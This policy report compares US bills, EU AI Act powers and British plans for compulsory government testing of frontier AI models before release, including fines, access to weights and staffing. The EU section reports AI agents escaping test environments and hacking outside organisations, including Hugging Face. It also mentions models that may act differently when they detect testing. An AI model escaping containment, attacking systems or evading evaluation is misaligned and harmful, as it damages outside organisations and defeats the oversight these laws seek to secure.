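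A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop the tests that determine which models meet the definition. Five federal bodies, including the NSA and the Treasury, would choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employer. The board would have to meet within 120 days of enactment, but it would have no deadline for finishing the tests, and the duty to give access has no separate starting date. Developers could therefore have to give the NSA access before the board had determined which models the law covers. The lack of finished tests would also make the law harder to defend in court, because courts in the search cases have favoured neutral criteria.

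The NSA could not block a release. Its director would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", an arrangement King & Spalding call "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The agency would also run a secure test-bed where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could test an unreleased model against their own systems. This resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the government would set the terms of entry. The bill directs the NSA to build the test-bed with resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which was no longer in force, a sign of hasty drafting.

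King & Spalding point out the first three of these gaps, and the bill's wording leaves at least three more:

- **Unfinished tests.** The developer may release the model after 21 days even if the NSA has barely started.
- **Disputed results.** A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake has no procedure for challenging it.
- **Classified findings.** The bill does not explain how a company would take part in a review whose contents its staff may not be allowed to see.
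- **Later changes.** The developer does not have to release the version that the NSA tested, and it is unclear when an update counts as a new model.
- **Custody of the weights.** The section on testing protects proprietary information when researchers publish, but has no rule on who may copy the weights or when the NSA must delete them.
- **Internal use and limited releases.** A model that only the developer's staff use is not in commerce. A release to selected partners probably is, although the section's heading refers to "public release".

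The last gap matters because the most dangerous models may reach partners long before they reach the public. Anthropic would have had to give Mythos Preview to the NSA by 17 March if the Glasswing launch on 7 April 2026 had counted as commerce, but the bill would not have applied to the launch if only a public release had counted.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S.2938, would assign testing to the Department of Energy. The department is a plausible choice because its laboratories, which design American nuclear weapons, have powerful computers and staff with security clearances. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

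Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which is more than Warner asks for. The bill's examples include the underlying code, training data, weights and details of how the developer trained the system.

A developer that refused to take part in the tests could not lawfully deploy the system, and would face a penalty of $1 million a day for deploying it anyway. Publishing an open-source model counts as deployment, so it would also require participation. The bill does not require a good result before release. In practice, though, the department could keep a developer out of compliance, and so prevent deployment, by repeatedly asking for more material.

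The Energy Department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The options would include nationalising the most advanced AI systems, which probably made the bill harder for other Republicans to support.

### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI tests

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

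Under the blueprint, CAISI would first have to build up its staff and equipment. It would then test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

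Khan objects that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose five developers each release three covered models a year, and one CAISI team needs four weeks to test each model. Even if the releases are evenly spaced, the team can test only 13 of the 15 models before release. If all five developers launch a model in the same month, four of those five go out untested. CAISI's present budget of $10 million would not pay for many teams. Khan notes that a House draft implied about $100 million a year, and expects more of that to go to scarce experts and classified facilities than to computing power.

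OpenAI reasonably wants a deadline, since an underfunded agency could otherwise delay a harmless product for months. Khan's alternative, a short extension when CAISI runs late, would address this without releasing the model automatically.

The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this years before CAISI has methods to replace those laws, particularly methods for measuring whether people could lose control of a model. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests. Some of this collaboration is unavoidable because most of the experts work at those companies, but Khan wants CAISI to publish the methods and have the final say over them.

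Anthropic proposed a much stricter framework eight days later. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In 2025, by contrast, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Dario Amodei had asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk. Anthropic's change of position makes it harder to argue that every leading developer would resist compulsory testing.

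### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill would rely on private testers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

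The verifier could demand timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, for both internal and released models. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier would have to report any serious limits on what it saw. The power to question staff is valuable because it is one of the things S.5061 lacks. But the verifier's regular reports could be six months apart, so a developer that releases a model every four months could launch one between reports, though Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time.

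The developer would choose and pay the verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to address this, and it would require Commerce to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, which is a serious threat to a small firm with few clients. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, removing another reason to be careful.

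Unlike Warner's bill, the FRONTIER Act contains an emergency approval power. If the commerce secretary found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend its release, development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 more. Courts could review final orders but could consider only constitutional claims against provisional ones.

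The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to be a response to the export directive against Anthropic, but it might not have prevented that directive, because a commerce secretary could say that a similar order was about foreign intelligence services rather than an imminent catastrophe.

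| | Hawley–Blumenthal | OpenAI's blueprint | Warner | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | CAISI | NSA | Licensed private verifier |
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Most capable" models | Dangerous abilities | Developers with very high revenue and AI spending |
| What testers get | Code, data and weights on request | Unspecified | Weights and software to run them | Records, staff and systems |
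| After a bad result | No express power to block | Developer decides and must publish its response | Developer decides | Commerce can suspend the model in an emergency |
| Penalty for refusing access | $1 million a day | Unspecified | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day |

### Would the fines deter a large developer?

Under S.5061, NIST's director would report a violation to the attorney general, who would have to notify the developer and give it seven days to correct the violation. The developer could do that only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Otherwise it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. Handing over the weights late would not stop the fine immediately, because the NSA would still have to test the model and write the guidance.

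OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The minimum fine is 0.09% of a day's revenue, or about 80 seconds' worth, and the Hawley–Blumenthal penalty is about 13 minutes' worth.

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would raise its revenue by 5%, and a competitor is about to launch. Waiting 21 days for the NSA would cost OpenAI about $114 million in sales. Releasing the model at once and paying the minimum fine for 21 days would cost $2.1 million. Even if running the model used up nine-tenths of the extra revenue, the remainder would be about five times the fine. The minimum fine would exceed the extra revenue only if the model raised revenue by less than 0.09%, and few companies would rush to release such a model.

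The right to correct a violation further weakens the threat. If the attorney general's notice came ten days after release, the developer could sell the model for 17 days, withdraw it and pay no fine. Withdrawing a popular product would annoy customers, which is probably a better deterrent than the fine. But a developer that had published its weights could not withdraw copies already downloaded.

The bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day and no maximum, so a judge could impose much more. But it gives no guidance on when to do so, and a developer planning a launch might reasonably expect a fine near the minimum. Refusing the NSA would also hurt a company's chances of winning federal contracts. A fine based on revenue would be a more dependable deterrent. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $1.2 billion for a company with annual turnover of about $40 billion. Warner's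 minimum fine would take 33 years to reach that amount.

Court orders may matter more than any of these sums. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to admit the verifier, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison. S.5061 directs the attorney general to enforce the testing requirement but does not mention injunctions. Amending it to let a court block a release until the NSA had its 21 days would probably strengthen enforcement more than multiplying the fine by ten.

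### Why the state laws rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information about their frontier models, but neither law lets state officials test a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on the risks of each new frontier model. They must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to involve any. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and large developers must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

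California and New York both considered stricter rules than the ones they enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost whether or not they were used for anything risky. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency backed by outside checks. SB 53 mainly adopted the recommendation on transparency. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

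States also have practical reasons to require reports rather than testing. A small office can read reports, but testing needs specialists whom even CAISI struggles to hire, and states have no classified information about weapons to compare a model's answers against. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a duty to publish added little work for them and drew less opposition.

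Disclosure can still help evaluators, because if a company has to reveal that no outsider tested its model, customers and journalists can ask why. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have limited that influence by barring states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including any duty to give an auditor access to a model or its weights.

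### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Some leading AI companies have instead proposed that the industry set up its own body to oversee safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding.

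Although FINRA is a self-regulatory body, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It can demand their records and testimony, and can fine, suspend or expel those who refuse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI body with the same powers could inspect models as a condition of membership, without a separate government demand each time. It could also charge members enough to pay salaries that CAISI cannot match.

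All of this depends on a statute that makes membership compulsory. Without one, a developer that disliked an inspection could leave, and the body would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years. Even with a statute, the body could not have the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot exercise that power alone. The comparison with FINRA also fails because an AI body would have so few important members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily dictate its rules. An AI body would have about five members that mattered, and each would be helping to write the tests for its own next model.

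### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. That deadline applies to S.5061 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not to OpenAI's blueprint, which was never a bill. King & Spalding judged in July that S.5061 was unlikely to pass in its original form before the session ended, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been pending for more than a year. If either bill lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

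The House proposals have changed most. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Two stronger proposals have since been added to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and the commerce secretary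 could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would close the largest gap in Warner's bill, because the evaluators would already be on site when a developer finished training. They would also work beside the engineers whose help they need. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three current bills, but note that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until January 2029. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but until the evaluators arrived, the secretary would have to rely largely on evidence that developers chose to provide.

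Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the prospects of all these proposals. Each would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as opposed to regulation. But the White House has begun to ask for something similar without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

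## The European Union's power to demand access, in force since August 2026

The EU already has a statute that lets officials test a frontier model without the developer's consent, while Congress is still considering its bills. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can now enforce them. The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents, demand access to a model and have a dangerous one withdrawn. As of early December, the only publicly known uses of these powers were requests for information.

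The access power matters most for models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

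### From questions to recall

The Commission's mildest power is to request information from developers. Under the official text of *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, this covers the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also ask the Commission to send a request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least a third of the panel's members must support this.

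The European Commission's *Article 92* contains the access power. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- **Compliance.** The Office wants to know whether a developer is meeting its duties, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk.** The Office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole from one of the most capable models, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel adopts alerts by simple majority.

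The second ground is faster because the Office does not have to send questions first and find the answers inadequate. The words "in particular" also suggest that the Office can act without an alert. If a newly released model turned out to be much better at hacking than its developer had expected, the Office could go straight to an evaluation.

On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's agreement. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and must give its reasons and a deadline. As in EU competition cases, no judge has to approve the request beforehand, and a developer that challenges it in court would normally have to comply while the case is pending.

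Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission may require a developer to meet basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Access is therefore a legal step towards ordering better safeguards, as well as a way to learn about the model. Article 93 does not set this condition for a recall, but the Commission would struggle to convince a court that recalling an untested model was proportionate.

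A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This may be the most attractive outcome for the developer, since it avoids both a fine and a public finding that the company broke the law.

### The fine for refusing access

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for every breach by a developer of general-purpose models, including a refusal of access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) mistakenly gives the maximum for denying access as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match a different article, on misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

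The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. On Christoph's figures, the maximum would have been €100 million. The €15 million alternative only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. It raises their maximum fine but does not set a minimum.

The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission has to show that the refusal was intentional or negligent, and must consider how serious it was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

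A fine would also take time, because the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it decides. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating an amount, but neither it nor the procedural rules set a daily rate. EU competition law, by contrast, lets the Commission charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, which would be about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. A developer could probably keep evaluators away from a new model for two months before it owed anything, though it would still risk a very large fine later.

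### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 leaves many details open. It mentions source code but not weights, and a developer could have argued that weights are not source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in these details. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the power itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

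Depending on the aim of the evaluation, the Commission may ask for:

- an API connection
- "internal access"
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it.

The access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and the regulation does not set this as an upper limit. If a company's engineers can use a helpful-only version or read the raw chain of thought, the Commission can ask for the same. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train a helpful-only version if none existed, but evaluators with access to the weights could try to remove the model's refusals themselves.

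Each decision must specify the tools, components and conditions of access and set a deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, which matter because a developer could obey an order for access but make the connection too slow to be useful. In 2024 the American and British institutes gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges. If each attempt takes 100 steps, this test alone requires 40,000 calls to the model, which would take almost 28 days at one call a minute. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

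The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. AISI had to negotiate for something similar in 2023. However, logs help a company notice when an intruder has taken over an account, and attackers would value an unlogged connection to a model that is good at hacking. The Commission would need its own security measures to make up for the missing logs.

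Access must be "appropriate to the objectives" of the evaluation, in line with the proportionality principle that European courts apply to inspections. A demand for the model's weights would be easiest to justify if officials suspected that the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

The regulation has no rule on help from the developer's staff. The Commission can demand written information, and might argue that withholding working code for fine-tuning is a constraint that impedes the evaluation. But it has no express power to require the developer to lend engineers for a few weeks, or even to question them, as a verifier could under the FRONTIER Act.

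### Outside experts and trade secrets

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. Because the Commission selects the experts, the developer cannot choose a lenient tester, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

The European Commission has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, when it assesses an expert's independence. Such contracts could count against the people who know the most about testing frontier models. Apollo Research, for instance, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission does not have to reject an expert because of these contracts, which seems sensible while there are so few experienced testers. The developer may object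 to an appointment, but can end it only by proving "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify.

Experts must have adequate security before the Commission appoints them, and must keep what they learn confidential. The Act's general confidentiality rule also applies to them. Under that rule, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. The regulation refers to "access to" the weights and does not mention a copy, so the Commission could have its evaluators work on the developer's servers.

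Secrecy is harder to maintain if the Commission seeks a fine, because the accused company then has a right to see the evidence, which may include secrets from a competitor or a customer. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted files, but not its own employees. If the Commission rejects a claim that something is secret, the owner has a week to object before the Commission discloses it.

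### Stopping a release in an emergency

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

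This is the closest the EU comes to an approval power. It requires a suspected breach, so the Commission could not use it against a developer that had followed every rule and still built something dangerous. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Act's chapter on supervising these models does not mention interim measures, and a developer could argue that the Commission cannot give itself a major new power through a regulation meant to settle procedure. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that a competition law implicitly allowed interim measures. It could also argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

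### The Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the voluntary Code of Practice. The underlying duties bind every developer, so a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets them.

Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories test a model themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate it before its release. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After the release, signatories give independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

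| | External evaluation under the Code | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission |
| When it happens | Before release, with more research access afterwards | After release, and perhaps earlier |
| Access | What the test needs, on terms the developer arranges | What the Commission's decision specifies |
| If the developer refuses | It has to justify this to the AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of turnover |

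The two kinds of evaluation complement each other. The Code provides for testing when it is most useful but lets the developer choose the tester. Article 92 removes that choice, but would probably be used later. If there are too few qualified evaluators, a developer can also truthfully report that it found none, and the Code's second exception then lets it go without external testing.

Signatories of the Code can expect lighter scrutiny. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise them "increased trust", while other developers should expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. Meta was the best-known developer outside the Code in May 2026. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Lighter scrutiny and this consideration in setting fines are the kind of rewards that sustain cooperation in Scholz's model.

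Signing does not exempt a company from investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that faced the most questions in autumn 2026, had both signed.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. Mätzler found the Office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and thought the requests, each titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than they sounded.

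Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received such requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, these companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers got no questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Good informal relations seem to have spared these developers a formal demand.

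The safety questions covered protection against theft of the models, whether by people or by an AI, and how developers monitor use after release. They also covered how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outside. Through this last group of questions, the Commission can use its information power to learn whether developers are keeping their voluntary commitments on testing, without running a test itself. A company that gave its evaluators four days with a restricted API would have to say so, and could be fined for a false answer.

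Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not responding.

The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Merits & Tree linked the August requests to these incidents. The link is plausible for the safety questions, but the copyright questions had nothing to do with hacking. A new regulator would probably have begun with routine requests anyway.

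The link is much clearer for the requests that followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

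This sequence is some of the best evidence so far of how voluntary and compulsory methods work together in Europe. The companies cooperated first, the regulator found the result incomplete, and it then had a legal way to ask for the rest. The companies' replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formal request produced anything that another informal request would not have.

In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission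 had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

That statement came 102 days after the first requests, and it implies that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had received an access decision under Article 92. No report mentions one addressed to any other developer. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce such a decision, so an undisclosed one is possible but unlikely. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September under an agreement with Anthropic.

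In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. An evaluation under Article 92 could check the test results if the Office had people who could repeat the tests.

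### Models still in testing

The investigations may fail because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, given inline in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. Merits & Tree argues that the duties to document, evaluate and secure a model and to report serious incidents all assume that the model is already on the market. Lawyers made a similar point to Euronews in October.

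The Commission has a much better chance of winning the first of two disputes, over whether it can punish a developer for careless testing. Both companies already sell models in the EU, so they are subject to the Act. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of these models, as well as from their release and use. The word "development" would mean little if this duty began only at release. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can happen during training. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, though it may have done so only as a precaution.

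The reply is that Article 55 refers to the development of "general-purpose AI models", a term whose definition excludes models in development. On that reading, the duty covers a model's development only once the model has been released, when the regulator can look back at how the company built it. The Commission could still examine the incidents if OpenAI and Anthropic later released the models involved, or if those models were versions of ones already on sale. Whether it can do so could therefore depend on which versions escaped.

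The second dispute is over whether the Commission can demand access to a model before release, and its position on this is weaker. Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a prototype is not one. An implementing regulation cannot widen a definition in the Act, although this one refers to "preventing" a model from reaching the market, which suggests that the Commission expects to act before a launch. The Commission could therefore win the first dispute and fine a developer for a badly secured test, but still have no right to examine that developer's next model until its release.

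*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, delivered in July, said that "testing models before they are released is key to reducing risk". The Act requires the developer to do this testing. In the first section's example, the model is released on day 30. If the AI Office had to wait until then, and had already consulted the Board, it would connect on day 34 and have full results on day 62, more than a month after the public got the model.

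A release to a few selected customers in the EU probably counts as placing a model on the market, since the Act covers any commercial supply, paid or free. A release only in the United States does not count, so a developer that launches later in Europe delays the date from which the Commission can demand access.

The gap matters because warning signs can appear long before launch. Merits & Tree reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the best time for an outside evaluator to see the model was weeks before the breach became public. Illinois's AI safety law explicitly covers development, but its main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

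### Who would do the testing

The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so the office might not be ready to use full access if it got it. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The Office will have to choose a few models to test, because a rough calculation suggests that testing them all would take more than half of its safety unit's time. Suppose five developers each release three frontier models a year, and the Office tests each one for the four risks that the Code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If each test takes four people 20 working days, the total is 15 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 4,800 days of work. Forty people working 220 days a year provide 8,800 days, and they also have to read developers' reports and answer letters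 from lawyers. The power to choose models freely is useful only if the Office can tell from the documents which ones deserve a closer look.

Expertise is probably scarcer than staff. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser, partly to support testing and evaluation. The Scientific Panel adds 60 people, but most of them work in academia and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, can advise the Office on which model to examine and how, but its members cannot easily leave their jobs for a month to run the tests. Virkkunen also promised a call for proposals to strengthen the EU's capacity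 to evaluate models, especially for hacking, and aims to have that capacity in operation by 2027.

The Office is still working out how to use employee-level access, which it has been able to demand since August. In November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access to its staff, documents and internal models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings. These questions are basic, but it is better to ask them before the first evaluation than during it. Embedded evaluators who came by agreement could also see unreleased models, which the Commission may have no right to demand.

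According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Lena considers access necessary but doubts that it is enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which developers would have to disclose but could still make as they saw fit. The Office can already solve part of this problem, since it decides what to test and for how long in its own evaluation. But someone must still decide how much dangerous help is too much, and the Code largely leaves developers to set their own limits.

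The Commission can also get information from people inside the companies. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a whistleblower tool, as well as a complaints channel for businesses that build on the models. A tip from an engineer about a hidden test result could save a small team weeks of searching and would give the Commission grounds for a precise request.

Even a well-staffed office would not impose fines quickly. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. It imposed the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. If an AI case opened in January 2027 took as long, the decision would come in January 2029. By then, a developer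 that releases a new model every four months would have released six more models.

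## Britain from agreements to a proposed statutory power, 2024 to 2026

Britain hired its testers before it had a law for them to use, whereas the EU passed its law first. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The Sunak government set it up inside a department in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, so it could start work within months but had no special powers. English law requires officials to have legal authority, beyond a minister's wishes, to enter a company's premises or take its property, and AISI has none. Some British regulators have inspection powers over AI companies. The Information Commissioner, for example, can examine how a developer handles personal data, but not whether its model can write malware.

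In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created the inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has the opposite problem, since it has the inspectors but not the law. The precedent supports compulsory access more strongly than the speech did, because the 1833 Act let inspectors enter a working mill without the owner's consent.

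### Labour's promise of binding rules

In May 2024, before Labour took office, the House of Commons science committee raised press reports that AISI could not get access to some models to test them before release. Its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, as Computer Weekly reported.

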